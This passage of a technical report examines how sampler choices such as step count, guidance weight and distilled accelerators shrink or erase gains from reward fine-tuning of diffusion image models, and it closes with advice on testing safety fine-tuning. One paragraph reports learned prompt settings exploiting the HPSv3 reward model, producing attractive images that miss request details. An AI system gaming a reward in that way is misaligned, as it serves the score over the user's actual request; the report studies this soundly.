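Even if the outputs did add exactly, the gain could shrink. In the exactly solvable model, the original network's ODE never moves the sample, so one step is exact and the ideal accelerator changes nothing. The reward-tuned network's ODE does move the sample, and adding that accelerator does not correct the error from taking only a few coarse steps. With Euler steps over T = 5, the tuned network's mean output is 0.71a at eight steps, 0.50a at four and 0.03a at one. A consistency student distilled from the tuned network would reach 0.99a in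 one step.

This example is extreme because the accelerator learns nothing that could help the tuned model. In a real image model, most of the path from noise to image is probably similar before and after tuning, so an accelerator made for the original may still work well on the tuned version. But the example shows why a good result on the original model doesn't guarantee one on the tuned model.

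Measuring the retained gain requires four scores: the original and the tuned model, each with and without the adapter. Leaving out the original with the adapter could be very misleading. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, SDXL scored 27.15 on HPSv2.1 at 50 steps, its LCM version scored 17.68 at two steps, and its Lightning version scored 26.36 at one. The LCM version lost 9.47 points, more than the 6.04 that ReFL added to SDXL, so a tuned model with such a speed-up could score below the original without it, even if the whole gain from tuning survived.

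### Turning guidance on after tuning

Image-generation software often lets users choose the solver, the step count and the guidance weight. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GuidanceNFT*, measured the effect of changing the guidance weight. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT, which trains without guidance, and then generated images without guidance (a scale of 1) and with it (a scale of 4). The PickScore row comes from a model trained on PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore together.

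| Score | Base, no guidance | Tuned, no guidance | Base, guidance | Tuned, guidance | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.283 | 0.855 | 0.636 | 0.565 | −0.12 |
| Text rendering | 0.113 | 0.971 | 0.532 | 0.235 | −0.35 |
| PickScore | 20.69 | 23.51 | 22.38 | 22.99 | 0.22 |

With guidance turned on, the original model did better than the tuned models on two of the three scores. The advantage from tuning shrank partly because guidance greatly improves the original model. But the tuned models' own scores also fell, and the text-rendering model lost about three-quarters of its score.

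The guidance formula suggests a reason. With scale w, the velocity is

v_empty + w (v_prompt − v_empty)

where v_prompt is the network's prediction with the prompt and v_empty its prediction without it. If tuning changes these by d and d₀, the guided velocity changes by wd + (1 − w)d₀, which is 4d − 3d₀ at a scale of 4. When tuning changes both predictions equally, the guided velocity also changes by d. When it changes only the prediction with the prompt, guidance multiplies the change by four, and the sampler can overshoot badly.

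Another possible cause is that tuning damages the prediction the model makes without the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this on SiT-XL/2 by restoring the original version of that prediction after tuning, but the guided reward still rose and then fell as training continued.

Guidance does not always hurt a model tuned without it. It raised the ImageReward score of the Adjoint Matching model, and Choi and colleagues' models did well with guidance they had not used in training. The effect seems to depend on the training method and on how far training goes.

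Using guidance during DiffusionNFT training without a correction made the model collapse. A guided velocity is generally not the true velocity of the images it generates, and this mismatch distorts DiffusionNFT's updates. GuidanceNFT trains a second network on the guided images to estimate the true velocity and uses it to correct the loss. This network is not needed for generation.

With guidance on, the corrected method scored 0.877 on GenEval and 0.974 on text rendering when it trained on those rewards. The model trained on text rendering scored 0.488 on GenEval, which it had not trained on, compared with 0.035 for ordinary DiffusionNFT without guidance and 0.636 for the original model with guidance. These tests used the same guidance scale as training, so they show that a developer can tune for a setting users want, but not that the result works at other scales. Liu and colleagues did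 vary the scale after tuning ELF-B, a text diffusion model, and the tuned model kept a better balance between fluency and variety than the original.

### Recommended and learned settings

Developers can reduce such mismatches by publishing the settings they designed the model for. For DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind publishes the block length, the maximum of 48 steps, the two entropy thresholds and the temperature range, and notes that other samplers can also work well. Such recommendations are most useful when developers also report which settings they used in training and how much scores drop under other settings.

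Another option is to learn the settings and leave the model's weights unchanged. In July 2026, Lim and Gandelsman trained a language model to choose, based on a user's prompt, how the prompt wording, the negative prompt (a description of what to avoid), the guidance weight and the noise levels should change during generation. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev with 50 steps. The table shows how often Gemini, another AI model, preferred the resulting images to those made with the default settings.

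| Learned setting | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | 60.1% | 60.3% |
| Negative prompt | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Guidance weight | 54.8% | 48.9% |
| Noise levels | 51.5% | 51.0% |

The learned noise levels stayed close to the default ones and brought almost no benefit. The margin of error in the paper's main comparisons on these prompts was about five points, so 51% is indistinguishable from an even split. The time grid may already be good enough at 50 steps to leave little to gain, but it could matter more at four steps.

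Lim and Gandelsman also found that learned settings can exploit a reward model even when the image model stays fixed. When they trained the prompt wording for FLUX.1-dev on HPSv3 instead of Gemini's judgments, the results beat the defaults 67.5% of the time according to HPSv3 but only 12.5% according to Gemini. The images were attractive but often didn't match details of the request.

They did not learn the solver or the step count, and they did not compare a model before and after reward tuning. Their results therefore don't show whether better settings could recover a gain that a sampler change had reduced.

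*D2PO* (Kim, Choi and Han, 2026) learns the time grid and the guidance weight at each step specifically for few-step generation. Earlier methods trained a few-step sampler to copy one with more steps, which the paper shows can fail when the difference is large. One such method produced good four-step images when it copied a five-step sampler, but severe artifacts when it copied an eight-step one. D2PO instead uses the current settings to generate one image on a coarse grid and another on a finer grid, and treats the finer one as preferred. It then adjusts the settings to move the few-step output towards the preferred image. The preferred images also improve during training because they are generated with the updated settings.

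This approach could suit a reward-tuned model because it leaves the tuned weights unchanged and learns from the model's own more accurate output. But it also changes the guidance weight, and that change alone erased the gain in two of the GuidanceNFT comparisons. Anyone using it on a tuned model would need to check the original reward as well as image quality.

### Testing safety-related fine-tuning

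Some fine-tuning aims to stop a model from producing certain outputs. Passing a test under one sampler does not show that the model would pass under another. Average scores are a poor guide because a few failures may matter but would hardly change the average. If a model produces 3,000 test outputs without a failure, the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000 (with 95% confidence), but this estimate applies only to the prompts and settings in the test.

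A release test should therefore vary the amount of sampling noise, the step count, the solver and time grid, and the guidance weight. It should include the recommended settings, the extremes the software allows and some combinations, since a model may tolerate fewer steps and stronger guidance separately but not together. The result at the setting where the model performs worst is more informative than the average, and ArcFlow similarly chooses robot policies by their results at their worst step count.

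Merged and distilled versions need their own tests because their weights are different. A student model learns from the prompts used in distillation. If those prompts rarely include the requests that the safety training addressed, the student has little opportunity to copy the teacher's responses to them. A student distilled from the original model instead of the tuned one has no safety tuning to copy.
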